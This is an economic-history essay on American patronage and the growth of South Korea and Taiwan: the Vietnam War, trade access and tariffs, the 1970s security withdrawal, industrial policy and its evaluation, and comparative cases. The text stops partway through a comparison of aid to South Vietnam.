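The Vietnam War did not start South Korea's export boom, which was already under way by 1964, and this timing counts against treating the war as the main cause. War earnings were only 0.6% of national income even in 1965. Exports grew by about 44% a year from 1961 to 1965 and at almost exactly the same rate from 1964 to 1973. The war may have helped sustain that pace, which was harder from a larger base.

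In figures from Frank and colleagues, growth in manufacturing output rose from an average of about 15% a year in 1963–1965 to 24% in 1967–1969, when war earnings were highest. Manufacturing output was still growing by 16–18% a year in 1971 and 1972, after American contracts had fallen below 1% of output.

Other countries also earned a great deal from the war. In 1968 it brought in 7.8% of national income in Singapore and 4.7% in Thailand, compared with 3.5% in South Korea, according to Bank of Japan figures that Keunho Park cites. Singapore sent no troops, so a country could profit without fighting. Thailand industrialised more slowly than South Korea despite earning a larger share of its income from the war.

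Most of South Korea's exports were unrelated to the Vietnam War. Goods sold for the war over eight years were worth only about 5% of what Korean firms exported between 1968 and 1972. Another count, from a congressional report, puts war supplies at $400 million for 1966 to 1970, including only a fifth of exports to the United States. Asia News Network's *From $10 billion to $680 billion* lists plywood, textiles and wigs among the main exports of the 1960s. The United States bought almost half of all South Korean exports during the war years.

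## Access to the American market, 1960–1989

In 1960 the United States bought little from South Korea or Taiwan. Japan, their former ruler, bought 63% of South Korea's exports and 38% of Taiwan's. By 1970 the United States was the largest buyer from each, and exporters were earning the dollars that American aid had once supplied. How far this counts as patronage depends on whether Washington gave South Korea and Taiwan better terms than it gave other poor countries.

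### How much the United States bought

The table gives the American share of each country's exports. The figures for Taiwan come from the Council for Economic Planning and Development's *Taiwan Statistical Data Book* (2002) and those for South Korea from Frank, Kim and Westphal's *Foreign trade regimes and economic development* (1975).

| Year | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 11.5% | 6.7% |
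| 1965 | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| 1970 | 38.1% | 47.3% |
| 1973 | 37.4% | 31.7% |
| 1975 | 34.3% | – |
| 1980 | 34.1% | – |
| 1985 | 48.1% | – |
| 1990 | 32.4% | – |

The share of South Korea's exports going to the United States peaked at 52% in 1968. It fell in 1973, even though sales to the United States grew, because the yen had risen against the won and sales to Japan soared. For the rest of the period the share moved between roughly a quarter and two-fifths.

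Sales to the United States became large relative to the economies of Taiwan and South Korea. The economist Chi Schive puts Taiwan's total trade at 55% of output in 1970 and 102% in 1980. If exports were half of that trade, sales to the United States were about 10% of output in 1970 and 17% in 1980, compared with about 1% in 1960. In South Korea, exports were about a tenth of output by 1970, and sales to the United States were about 5% of output.

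South Korea sold about $417 million of goods to the United States in 1970, more than the record $383 million of aid it received in 1957. But its exporters spent about 44 cents of every dollar they earned on imported materials. If that share also held for exports to the United States, South Korea kept about $230 million from those sales. That was close to the aid it received in 1959 or 1960, when a dollar bought more.

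Taiwan and South Korea exported simple goods at first. In one year of the 1960s, according to Taiwan Today, Americans bought 55% of Taiwan's timber exports, mostly plywood, along with 42% of its canned pineapple and 31% of its textiles. South Korea's largest exports in 1970 were clothing (21% of the total), wigs (10%) and plywood (9%). By 1973 electrical machinery had overtaken wigs and plywood.

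### The rules for selling in America

Most of the tariff cuts that helped the two countries were also available to other countries. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, a government that lowered a duty for one member had to lower it for all. The United States gave the same rates to most non-communist countries outside the agreement, including Taiwan, which had left in 1950. *How Much of South Korea's Growth Miracle Can be Explained by Trade Policy?* (Connolly and Yi, 2012) estimates that the average tariff on manufactures in the rich countries fell from about 14% in 1962 to 5% in 1989.

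American law also favoured goods that foreign factories assembled from American parts. Under item 807.00 of the tariff schedule, an importer paid duty on the value of the finished product minus the value of those parts. Item 806.30 did much the same for American metal processed abroad and returned for finishing.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan assembles an electronic device from $2 of American parts and $1 of local work, and each government charges a 10% tariff. The total duty depends on the rules in both countries.

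| Taiwan's duty on the parts | American duty on the device | Total duty |
|---|---|---|
| Charged | On the full value | $0.52 |
| Waived for exporters | On the full value | $0.30 |
| Waived for exporters | Only on the value added in Taiwan | $0.10 |

Under the least favourable rules, two 10% tariffs cost the factory 52 cents for each dollar of work it does. Taiwan's exemption for exporters removes 22 cents of that cost, and the American rule removes another 20, so the clients' policies mattered about as much as American policy.

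In January 1976 the United States also began admitting many products from developing countries duty-free. The Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)* (2019) calls the programme nonreciprocal, meaning that the exporting country did not have to lower its own tariffs in return. Congress excluded most clothing and footwear, which were among the main exports of South Korea and Taiwan. At least 35% of a product's value also had to come from the exporting country, so the device in the example would have narrowly failed to qualify.

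The tariff preferences arrived too late to explain how the two countries broke into the American market. The share of Taiwan's exports going to the United States more than tripled between 1960 and 1970, then fell slightly over the next decade, even though the preferences began mid-decade.

Textile quotas worked against both countries. From 1962 an international agreement let importing countries limit imports of cotton goods. In October 1971 Washington got South Korea and Taiwan, along with Japan and Hong Kong, to restrain their exports of wool and synthetic textiles too. South Korea still had tens of thousands of soldiers in Vietnam at the time, so fighting beside the United States did not exempt it from the limits. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement brought all these fibres under one set of rules in 1974.

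The quotas did less damage than they might have, because they generally limited the quantity of exports rather than their value. A firm allowed to ship 100,000 shirts would earn $200,000 if it sold them for $2 each and $400,000 if it learned to make shirts worth $4. Quotas therefore rewarded established exporters for moving to better clothing. They also made it hard for new firms to enter the trade, since governments usually gave most of the quota to firms that had exported before.

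### What was special to allies

Wade argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had easy access to the American market because they mattered to American security. He contrasts them with Mexico, which American manufacturers passed over in the early years even though it bordered the United States. Military purchasing did favour allies, as South Korea's contracts during the Vietnam War show, but there is less evidence of favouritism in the tariff rules. A United States Tariff Commission report on the assembly provisions covers imports from Mexico, Hong Kong and the Caribbean as well as from Taiwan and South Korea, and more than a hundred countries and territories qualified for the 1976 tariff preferences.

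Washington may have been more generous in not requiring its clients to open their own markets in return. South Korea's average tariff was about 40% in 1962 and stayed high until the 1970s. The government largely ignored an American-sponsored proposal for a low, uniform tariff in 1966, yet its exporters kept their access to American buyers. Taiwan still controlled most categories of imports in the late 1960s.

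Taiwan also managed its currency for years without serious American opposition. Chen, Schive and Chu note in *Export Structure and Exchange Rate Variation in Taiwan* that Taiwan formally adopted a flexible exchange rate in 1979 but kept its currency almost fixed to the dollar until 1985. Its trade surplus grew from 0.05% of national income in 1980 to 17.87% in 1985. A surplus that large would normally push a currency up and make exports more expensive. Taiwan's central bank could prevent this by buying the dollars that exporters brought home.

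But other poor countries also protected their industries. Wade points out that GATT put more pressure on rich countries to open their markets than on poor ones, and India and Brazil kept high barriers. South Korea and Taiwan differed in that Washington had unusual leverage over them. Washington had withheld aid to make South Korea devalue, yet it made no comparable effort to open the country's home market to American goods. Because aid covered their trade deficits, the two governments could also protect chosen industries while importing heavily for other industries.

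Security was probably not the only reason for this tolerance. In the 1960s both markets were too small for American exporters to lose much by being shut out. Washington lost patience in the 1980s, when the two countries' surpluses had grown large but the Cold War was still going on. If security had been the only reason, the tolerance should have lasted longer. The advantage that only clients had was therefore mainly time. Their firms could grow behind protection for about two decades before the United States used its leverage against that protection.

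### From assembling calculators to investing abroad

Taiwan opened an export processing zone beside Kaohsiung harbour in 1966. Factories there could import machines and parts duty-free as long as they exported what they made. Foreign electronics companies brought components and designs, and Taiwan supplied workers at far lower wages than the companies paid in their home countries. The zone in effect applied the second line of the table above, and products with American parts could qualify for the third.

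Outside the zone, local companies also took on assembly work. In an example Wade takes from the political scientists Mitchell Bernard and John Ravenhill, Japanese companies such as Casio, Canon and Sharp began in the 1970s to have Taiwanese firms assemble cheap calculators. The Japanese companies supplied the production equipment and the key parts, including the displays, and sold the calculators under their own names. The Taiwanese firms had to assemble the calculators cheaply, on time and to a standard the Japanese companies would accept, but they did not need to design them or have a brand or shops abroad.

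One of these firms, Jinbao Electronics, opened its own calculator factory in Thailand in 1990, after long consultation with Sharp. Less than two decades earlier, Jinbao had been assembling goods for foreigners. At the new factory, Thai workers did the less skilled jobs that Taiwanese workers had once done. Taiwanese managers ran the plant, and the head office in Taipei handled purchasing and administration.

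Jinbao had learned more about running factories than about making the most valuable parts. The displays and equipment for the Thai plant still came from Japan, Sharp was still the main customer, and Japanese firms took most of the profit. The case shows what a firm could learn by filling export orders, but Wade does not say how many of the calculators went to the United States, so it does not show how much of that learning depended on American buyers.

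Factory workers also gained from exports. Between 1965 and 1970, manufacturing employment in Taiwan grew by 9.4% a year and real manufacturing wages by 6.5%. Wages rose this fast even as employment grew because factories were drawing people out of farming and competing for those who remained.

### Estimates of what trade policy contributed

The economists Michelle Connolly and Kei-Mu Yi made the most direct estimate for South Korea, using a model with two economies, South Korea and the G7. Each can make some goods more efficiently than the other, and consumer goods take two stages to produce, so one economy can make the parts and the other can finish them. Connolly and Yi set the model to match South Korean manufacturing in the early 1960s, changed only the tariffs, and compared the outcome with what had happened by 1995.

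Output per worker in South Korean manufacturing rose from 17% of the G7 level in 1963 to 40% in 1995. The table shows how much of that catch-up each policy change explains in the 2012 draft of Connolly and Yi's study. They measure the catch-up in logarithms, which lets them add percentage gains.

| Change in the model | Share of the catch-up explained |
|---|---|
| South Korea exempts exporters' imported parts and machines from duty | 10.1% |
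| South Korea cuts its tariffs generally | −5.1% |
| Rich countries cut their tariffs | 6.3% |
| All of these together | 20.2% |

South Korea's general tariff cut lowers the prices of Korean goods relative to foreign ones, which reduces the value of what each worker makes. Koreans still gain, because their consumption rises by 6.4% relative to that of the rich countries.

Together, the changes explain 20% of the catch-up when Connolly and Yi make them all at once, compared with about 11% when their separate effects are added up. Lower American tariffs helped a country more if it also let its exporters buy parts and machines cheaply. Machines were especially important, since the combined effect falls by about 40% when Connolly and Yi rule out trade in investment goods. This fits Rodrik's view that much of the value of exports lay in the foreign machinery they paid for.

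A 2009 draft of the study attributed up to 32% of the catch-up to the tariff changes, while the published version, Connolly and Yi (2015), attributed 17%. Connolly and Yi consider this a lower bound, according to the American Economic Association's *Can trade policy drive economic development?* (2015), because the model holds technology fixed. Firms in the model can specialise, but they can't learn from their customers the way Jinbao did.

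The 6.3% in the table is the effect of all the rich countries together lowering their average tariff from 14% to 5%. South Koreans could already sell in the United States before those cuts, so none of these figures measures the value of the American market as a whole. A better counterfactual for American patronage would be a United States that refused most Korean goods, as it refused goods from communist China until the 1970s. Connolly and Yi did not simulate that, but South Korea would surely have lost more from it than from going without the tariff cuts. South Korea might have sold more to Japan and Europe instead, but in 1970 those markets together bought less from it than the United States did.

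### Why the same tariffs did not enrich other countries

If open access to the American market had been enough to make a country rich, many more countries would have become rich. Most poor countries outside the communist bloc paid the same ordinary tariffs as South Korea and Taiwan, and those that qualified for preferences often paid nothing. Few made much use of the preferences, and fewer than ten countries received most of the benefits.

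The usual reply is that market access helps only where firms can take advantage of it. A lower tariff on radios does nothing for a country that cannot make radios, or whose overvalued currency makes exporting them unprofitable. Frank and colleagues offer some evidence that the ability to produce was the main limit on South Korea's exports. They compared manufactured exports from 1957 to 1970 with non-agricultural output, the exchange rate and export subsidies. Exports rose closely with output, while the exchange rate and subsidies had no statistically clear effect over the whole period. But the link with output may exist partly because exports raised output. The exchange rate and subsidies also seem to have mattered a good deal after 1963, although eight years of data are too few to say how much.

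Better evidence comes from 1989, when South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore lost their preferences. If only a small tariff advantage had kept other poor countries out of the American market, they should have been ready to take over the four economies' sales. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Economic Review* (1988) reported research suggesting that these other countries would gain little, and warned that the programme's benefits could fall by half. Imports under the programme fell by 45%, so the four had been making almost as much use of it as all the other eligible countries combined.

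The reply can become circular if the only evidence that a country's firms were able to respond to American access is that they did. South Korea and Taiwan have evidence from before the export boom, including widespread schooling and the mills and power stations that American aid had helped to build. American patronage therefore produced some of what made access to the American market valuable, but much of it had other sources.

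### The narrowing of access in the 1980s

From the late 1970s, American restrictions on particular goods spread beyond textiles. Washington negotiated limits on footwear from South Korea and Taiwan in 1977, on their colour televisions in 1979, and on South Korean steel in the mid-1980s. Such agreements were formally voluntary, but exporting governments usually accepted them because they expected something worse if they refused.

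Currencies became a larger dispute after 1985, when the United States and its main industrial partners agreed to push down the dollar. The yen rose sharply, but the Korean and Taiwanese currencies rose much less at first, which gave their exporters an advantage over Japanese rivals. Under American pressure, Taiwan let its currency rise from about 40 to the dollar in 1985 to about 26 at the end of 1989, and the won rose from about 890 to 680. In October 1988 the US Treasury formally accused both governments of manipulating their exchange rates.

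The loss of trade preferences was part of the same campaign. The Economic Policy Council's *Presidential Policy Directive* (1988), a paper prepared for the White House, records that most members of a trade review group thought South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had become too developed and competitive to need the preferences. The government announced within days that it would end them. The president's spokesman said the decision reflected the four economies' great success and was not a punishment. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Will Impose Tariffs on Variety of Products From Four Asian ‘Tiger’ Nations* reported that officials had said privately that Treasury Secretary James Baker, who wanted stronger Asian currencies, had started the process.

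The new duties averaged only about 5%, on goods such as toys and computer parts, so stronger currencies hurt exporters much more. A Taiwanese toy priced at NT$400 cost an American importer $10 in 1985 and more than $15 at the exchange rate of late 1989. A 5% duty on the original price would have added 50 cents. Exporters could accept lower profits to offset part of the increase, and their imported materials became cheaper.

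Taiwan also promised to reduce its trade surplus with the United States by 10% a year. The surplus fell by 24% in 1990, from $12.0 billion to $9.1 billion. EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes the decline in the American share of Taiwan's exports after 1984 to American protests. This explanation leaves out demand from China. Taiwanese firms traded with the mainland through Hong Kong, whose share of Taiwan's exports rose from 7% in 1986 to 13% in 1990.

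South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong protested at the GATT Council in February 1988 against losing their American trade preferences. SUNS's *Singapore, Korea and Hong Kong Protest GSP Exclusion* (1988) reports their argument that preferences for developing countries were supposed to be non-discriminatory. The United States withdrew the preferences the following January anyway. Taiwan could not object at the council because it had no seat there.

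## The weakening of American protection in the 1970s and the move into heavy industry

The United States began to reduce its protection of South Korea and Taiwan well before it narrowed their access to its market. Between 1969 and 1979 it withdrew about a third of its soldiers from South Korea, stopped recognising Taiwan's government and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Yet both countries kept growing fast and moved into steel, ships and chemicals. If American protection made growth possible, losing some of it should have slowed them down, whereas more danger should have made their rulers try harder if danger was what pushed them to build capable states.

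### What the defence treaties promised

The United States signed a mutual defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953 and another with Taiwan's government in December 1954. In both treaties, each party recognised that an armed attack on the other in the Pacific would endanger its own safety, and promised to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". This wording left Washington free to decide what to do. The members of the North Atlantic Treaty had gone further in 1949 by agreeing to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Korean and Taiwanese treaties also allowed either party to end them with a year's notice.

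American officials wanted to protect the two governments without letting them start a war. The Senate approved the Korean treaty on the understanding that it applied only to an external attack on South Korea, and an American general kept operational command of the South Korean army. The treaty with the Nationalists covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, and could extend to other territory only by mutual agreement. In an exchange of letters, the Nationalists agreed not to attack the mainland without American consent.

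American soldiers in South Korea made the promise to defend it more believable. Many were stationed between the border and Seoul, so a North Korean invasion would have killed Americans within hours, and a president would have found it hard to stay out of the war. Taiwan never had a comparable American ground force and relied mainly on the American navy and air force.

### How protection can help growth

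A security guarantee can raise investment by making it less likely that a war will destroy what people build. Suppose a factory earns 15% a year and its owner could earn 10% by investing abroad. If there is a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy the factory, its expected return is almost 14%. If the chance is 5%, the expected return falls to about 9%, and the owner would do better to invest abroad.

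The risk matters more for projects that take longer to pay off. A steel mill that needs 20 years to repay its cost has an 82% chance of surviving until then at the lower risk, but only a 36% chance at the higher one. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to build ports and schools or buy weapons. Rich refugees were already leaving Taiwan in June 1950, before the Seventh Fleet arrived, which suggests that people with money thought this way.

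This reasoning implies that a country losing its protector should build fewer steel mills. South Korea and Taiwan built more.

### Nixon's doctrine and the opening to Beijing

In July 1969 President Nixon told reporters on Guam that Asian countries would have to do more to defend themselves. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) summarises the policy as an end to direct military support for America's Asian allies. An earlier draft of *The long-term effects of industrial policy* (Choi and Levchenko 2025) quotes a narrower statement by Nixon, that the United States would keep its treaty commitments and send military and economic aid, but that a threatened country should take the main responsibility for providing soldiers.

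By early 1971 Nixon had withdrawn 20,000 troops from South Korea, a full division, leaving 42,000, even though South Korean troops were still fighting in Vietnam. Washington offered $1.5 billion over five years to modernise the South Korean army, but Korean officials had reason to fear that the remaining Americans would leave too. North Korea had sent 31 commandos to assassinate President Park in January 1968, and in 1972 its military spending was about twice the South's.

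Taiwan had a different problem, because its patron was making peace with its enemy. Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit Beijing. That October the United Nations General Assembly voted to give China's seat to the People's Republic. American diplomats had tried to keep a place for Taiwan, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was in Beijing preparing for the visit when the vote took place. In February 1972 Nixon committed the United States to the eventual goal of removing all its forces from Taiwan. Japan, the island's other main trading partner, recognised Beijing that September.

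President Carter went further than Nixon in both places. In 1977 he announced that all American ground combat troops would leave South Korea within four or five years, though aircraft would stay. Generals and members of Congress objected, and intelligence analysts concluded that the North Korean army was much larger than they had thought. Carter suspended the plan in July 1979, after only about 3,000 troops had left.

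He did carry out his decision on Taiwan. The United States recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979, and the defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. In April 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which replaced some of what Taiwan had lost. The act made it American policy to sell Taiwan defensive weapons and to regard any use of force against it as a matter of "grave concern", but it did not commit the United States to fight.

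Taiwan's economy hardly suffered. Output grew by more than 8% in 1979, and the United States kept buying about a third of the island's exports. Washington had withdrawn its defence guarantee but kept its market open, so exporters could still earn dollars. Investors may also have thought that the American navy would defend Taiwan whatever the law required.

### Why South Korea chose heavy industry

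In January 1973 President Park announced the heavy and chemical industry drive, which promoted six industries: steel, other metals such as copper and aluminium, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. South Korea had no arms industry, and its first attempts to make weapons had failed partly because the materials were not good enough. Kim Chung-Yum, the official who had recommended promoting exports in 1964, later wrote that the country could not build a defence industry without advanced heavy industry. On this reasoning, steel would go into basic weapons and electronics into guided ones, and the machinery industry would make the parts.

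Scholars disagree about how much the drive owed to the American withdrawal. Lane calls it fundamentally a response to insecurity. In the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy*, an economist who studied the drive says the main motive was to copy Japan, which had switched from light to heavy industry in the late 1950s and was exporting more than $10 billion of goods a year by 1967. When President Park announced the drive, he talked about exports. He wanted South Korea to reach the same $10 billion by the early 1980s, with heavy industry supplying well over half.

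The speech is weak evidence against the security motive, because a president asking foreigners for loans had good reason to talk about exports rather than weapons. The location of the new industrial complexes does not settle the matter either. The government put most of them in the southeast, the part of the country farthest from North Korea, but that region is also close to the port of Busan, and President Park and many of his officials were born there.

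The history of the steel mill suggests that the American withdrawal explains the timing and scale of the drive better than it explains why President Park wanted heavy industry. He had wanted it since 1961, eight years before Nixon spoke on Guam, but had lacked the money. By 1973 he had Japanese funds for the mill at Pohang, and fewer people could stop him because he had given himself near-dictatorial powers in late 1972.

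### How the government paid for it

The government directed money to the chosen industries mainly through loans. It controlled the banks, and half of all domestic credit was "policy loans", with interest rates about five percentage points below ordinary ones. The chosen industries also paid less tax and were exempt from most of the duty on imported machines and materials.

State-controlled banks also guaranteed foreign loans to selected firms. Choi and Levchenko found 369 of these loan contracts with manufacturers between 1973 and 1979 in the national archives. Together they were worth $18.7 billion in 2015 dollars, or 17% of South Korea's output in 1972. The average interest rate was 9% when American prices were rising by about 8% a year, so firms paid about 1% after inflation. A firm without such help might have to borrow on the illegal private market in Seoul at 30–40%, or 15–25% after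 Korean inflation.

A guarantee from a South Korean bank would have been worthless if North Korea had conquered the country. Real interest rates were low around the world in the 1970s, but foreign banks would hardly have lent at 1% if they had thought an invasion likely. South Korea was therefore borrowing to prepare for weaker American protection while its lenders still seemed to trust the protection it had.

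South Korea's economy grew by an average of 10.3% a year between 1973 and 1979. By Choi and Levchenko's count, the promoted industries increased their share of manufacturing output from 40% to 56% and their share of exports from 13% to 37%. Korean yards had mostly repaired American warships before the 1960s, according to AMRO (2026), a regional body that monitors Asian economies. By the early 2010s, South Korea was the world's largest shipbuilder.

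The drive ended when President Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979. Park's successors withdrew most of the special treatment and forced some of the new companies to merge.

### How much the drive achieved

Fast growth during the drive does not prove that the drive caused it, since the promoted industries might have grown anyway. Economists have tried to find out by comparing them with industries that the government did not promote:

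relative growth = (promoted after ÷ promoted before) ÷ (others after ÷ others before) − 1

If promoted industries grow sixfold while others grow threefold, their relative growth is 6 ÷ 3 − 1, or 100%. The comparison assumes both groups would have grown at the same rate without the policy.

Lane applies this method to industrial surveys from 1967 to 1986. The table gives his preferred estimates of how the promoted industries changed relative to others after 1972, averaged through 1986.

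| Outcome | Change relative to other industries |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
| Investment | +81% |
| Employment | +64% |
| Output per worker (value added) | +17% |
| Prices | −10% |

The employment figure is uncertain, since it falls to 32% with broader industry groupings. The promoted and unpromoted industries had followed similar paths before 1973, which supports the assumption behind the comparison. Investment in other industries also kept rising, so the drive did not simply divert investment from them. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other promoted goods grew faster too.

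Lane also measures how well the promoted goods sold abroad by dividing each product's share of South Korean exports by its share of world exports. If ships made up 2% of South Korean exports and 4% of world exports, the index would be 0.5. Before 1973 the index averaged 0.4 for promoted products and 1.27 for others. The policy raised it by about 13% for promoted products, which would take their average only to 0.45. But the effect was still growing when the drive ended, and the chance that a promoted product's index would exceed 1 rose by about 11 percentage points. An evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of this. The economist Jungho Yoo had argued in 1990 that the drive may have hurt South Korean exports compared with those of similar countries.

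Choi and Levchenko test whether the effects lasted by comparing individual firms, using the loan contracts and company accounts up to 2010. Firms that received loans may have been better run to begin with, so Choi and Levchenko make use of the government's favouring certain places as well as certain industries. They compare the growth of firms in the favoured southeast with that of firms elsewhere, first in the promoted industries and then in the others. If southeastern firms grew faster only in the promoted industries, the loans probably explain it.

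Choi and Levchenko find that doubling a firm's subsidised credit in the 1970s raised its sales growth between 1982 and 2009 by 8.3 percentage points in total, or about 0.3 points a year. The average loan lasted only six years, so the firms did not rely on this credit throughout the period. Choi and Levchenko think the firms learned by doing, as making more goods in the 1970s taught them to produce more efficiently later. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because location predicts lending only weakly once they allow for the influence of neighbouring firms. The comparison also leaves out firms that had closed by 2009, because it needs sales figures from both ends of the period.

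Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, reach a less favourable result using surveys of individual factories. They too find that output and output per worker grew faster in promoted industries and places. They also measure total factor productivity, which is how much factories produce from a given amount of labour and capital together. The average factory in promoted industries improved on this measure, but those industries as a whole did no better than others because too much of the labour and capital went to the wrong factories.

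For example, suppose one factory turns each dollar of labour and capital into $1.20 of goods and another turns it into $1.00. If the better factory has three-quarters of the resources, the average is $1.15. Now suppose both improve by 10 cents, but resources shift so that the worse factory has three-quarters of them. The average is still $1.15.

In the promoted industries and places, the top tenth of factories produced 65% of value added in 1968 and 93% in 1978. Elsewhere the share stayed at about 82%. Kim and colleagues think favouritism towards the chaebol contributed to this, although their data do not show who owned each factory. They estimate that productivity in the promoted industries would have been 40% higher in 1980 if the misuse of resources had not worsened relative to other industries. This estimate compares the drive with a better-run version of it, so it does not show whether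 South Korea would have been richer without the drive. They have capital figures only for 1968 and from 1978 onwards, so they cannot follow the change year by year.

Choi and Levchenko estimate that South Koreans would have been 3–4% worse off without the drive. Their model covers the whole economy and allows for firms losing business to subsidised rivals. Most of the benefit comes from later gains in productivity. This is a large return for a single policy, but it equals only about four months of growth at the 1970s rate. The drive changed what South Korea produced much more than it changed how rich the country became.

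### Taiwan's major projects and the licence from RCA

Taiwan's government also turned to heavy industry. In late 1973 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, announced what became known as the Ten Major Construction Projects. Six were for transport, including a north–south motorway, an international airport and two harbours. The others were a nuclear power station, an integrated steel mill, a shipyard and a petrochemical complex.

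Diplomatic isolation was only one reason for Taiwan's large public works. The island's roads and ports were overcrowded after a decade of rapid growth, and work on the motorway had begun in 1971. The government had also founded its steel company before Nixon went to Beijing. The projects supported employment after the oil price rise of 1973 pushed the world into recession. The steel company did well, but the shipyard had been designed to build huge oil tankers, and demand for them collapsed.

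The most important investment of the decade, in computer chips, was much smaller. In 1976 the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a Taiwanese state laboratory founded three years earlier, bought a licence from the American electronics company RCA to make chips. About 40 Taiwanese engineers trained at RCA's plants. The next year the institute opened a demonstration factory, which made chips for electronic watches, and in 1980 it used this work to set up a company, United Microelectronics.

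In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, to run the institute. Two years later he founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most chip companies at the time designed and made their own products, but TSMC would make only chips that other companies had designed, much as Taiwanese firms had assembled calculators for Japanese brands. The government supplied nearly half of the capital and the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter. Officials had to press Taiwanese businessmen to put up much of the rest.

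Taiwan built its chip industry with American technology and American-trained managers in the same years that Washington was withdrawing its recognition. RCA sold its licence for money, and the sale did not require a defence treaty. Danger also explains Taiwan's chips less convincingly than it explains South Korean steel. Wages were rising, and officials would have wanted more valuable exports than toys and assembled radios even if Beijing had been friendly.

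### Danger as a reason to build a capable state

The best-known theory that danger helped the two countries comes from Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005), in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*. A bureaucracy that can direct industry well is slow and difficult to build, and it takes away jobs and favours that a ruler could give to supporters. Doner and colleagues argue that South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore managed to build one because of pressure, whereas most scholars had thought it was because their officials were free from popular pressure.

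In their account, rulers build such states only when they face a restive population, a foreign enemy and a lack of natural wealth at the same time. They must then pay for both an army and benefits such as schooling, without oil money to cover the cost. They have to make the economy more productive, and cannot rely for long on keeping wages low. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand never faced all three problems together. GSDRC, a research service on governance, adds in its summary of the article that rulers there could neglect most institutions beyond those needed for property rights and stable prices.

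The theory helps explain South Korea's poor record under Rhee, because American aid gave him money much as oil would have. On this view, aid made reform less urgent, while a guarantee that left the rulers afraid would not necessarily have done so. In both countries, the aid cuts of the late 1950s came before reform, which fits the theory. But Rhee responded to the cuts with repression, so hardship alone did not produce a better state.

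In *Developmental states and threat perceptions in Northeast Asia* (2002), the political scientist Tianbiao Zhu puts more weight on the threat itself, connecting the rise of these states with how their leaders saw it. This could explain why the same enemy affected Rhee and President Park so differently. A leader who hopes to reunite the country soon by force wants soldiers now, while one who expects decades of rivalry has more reason to build the industry that will pay for soldiers later. James Lee's account of Taiwan's turn to exports describes a similar change of mind among the Nationalists.

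Neither argument explains the timing well if danger is the only cause. The danger was greatest around 1950, but fast growth began in the early 1960s, when the American guarantee was firm. The loss of protection after 1969 came too late to have started that growth. It probably made President Park push heavy industry harder and faster than he would have otherwise.

American protection and the threat of attack may have worked together to promote growth. The American guarantee made war unlikely enough for people to build factories and for foreigners to lend, while hostile neighbors kept rulers from feeling safe. The 1970s fit this account, because the American withdrawal frightened both governments long before it left either without protection. But almost any success can be explained afterward by saying the country faced the right amount of danger, so the account needs testing on other countries.

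### Threatened states that stayed poor

Doner and colleagues compare only seven countries, three of which built strong developmental states. Those three also shared other traits, including small territories and early success in exporting, so the comparison cannot show that vulnerability was the cause. Several countries outside the region had the same problems and did much worse.

Pakistan faced a larger enemy in India, had little oil and struggled to hold its own population together. It was also an American ally that found it could not count on American help. Washington stopped arms supplies during the war of 1965, and in 1971 Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, after an uprising and an Indian invasion. Pakistan's leaders responded to this unusually strong warning by nationalising much of industry and, like those of South Korea and Taiwan, by starting a nuclear weapons programme,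 but income per head grew far more slowly than in either.

Jordan is another difficult case for the theory. It lost the West Bank to Israel in 1967, fought Palestinian armed groups on its own territory in 1970 and had almost no oil, yet it did not become an industrial power. Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that foreign aid kept Jordan's rulers from ever running short of money, but South Korea and Taiwan had also received enormous amounts of aid. Unless the defenders specify in advance how much aid is too much, they can explain away any failure.

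North Korea is the closest comparison, since it shared the South's history and culture until 1945. Its rulers had plenty of reason to be afraid, because they faced a hostile army backed by the United States, which kept nuclear weapons in the South from 1958 to 1991. The North does not meet all of Doner and colleagues' conditions, since it had more minerals than the South and received Soviet and Chinese aid. It built heavy industry earlier than the South did under President Park, and by Bank of Korea estimates that Choi and Levchenko cite, its income per head stayed above the South's until the mid-1970s. The North then fell far behind. South Korean steelmakers and shipyards had to satisfy foreign customers and could use the dollars they earned to buy better machines. North Korea's factories had no such customers in the West, and its rulers' fear did not make up for the lack of them.

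## Comparison with South Vietnam, the Philippines and Hong Kong

South Vietnam received more American aid than South Korea and Taiwan combined, and North Vietnam conquered it in 1975. The Philippines had American money, American bases and better access to the American market than South Korea or Taiwan, yet by 1992 its income per head was about a third of South Korea's. Hong Kong, a British colony, grew about as fast as South Korea and Taiwan with almost no American aid. South Vietnam and the Philippines help show whether American patronage was enough to make a country rich, and Hong Kong helps show whether an economy in the region could grow rich without it.

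### What aid bought in South Vietnam

South Vietnam came into being in 1954, when France gave up Indochina and an international conference divided Vietnam between a communist North and an anti-communist South. The table gives Gray's totals, in 2011 dollars, for the economic and military aid the United States committed to each country up to 1975. The amounts per person use approximate 1960 populations.

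| Country | Total aid, billions | Share of all American aid | Aid per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (from 1946) | $69.1 | 9% | $2,800 |
| Taiwan (from 1946) | $41.8 | 6% | $3,800 |
| South Vietnam (from 1954) | $115.7 | 27% | $8,300 |

South Korea alone received slightly more aid than all of Latin America and the Caribbean. South Vietnam received even more, but most of the difference was military aid, since its economic aid was only about 12% larger than South Korea's.

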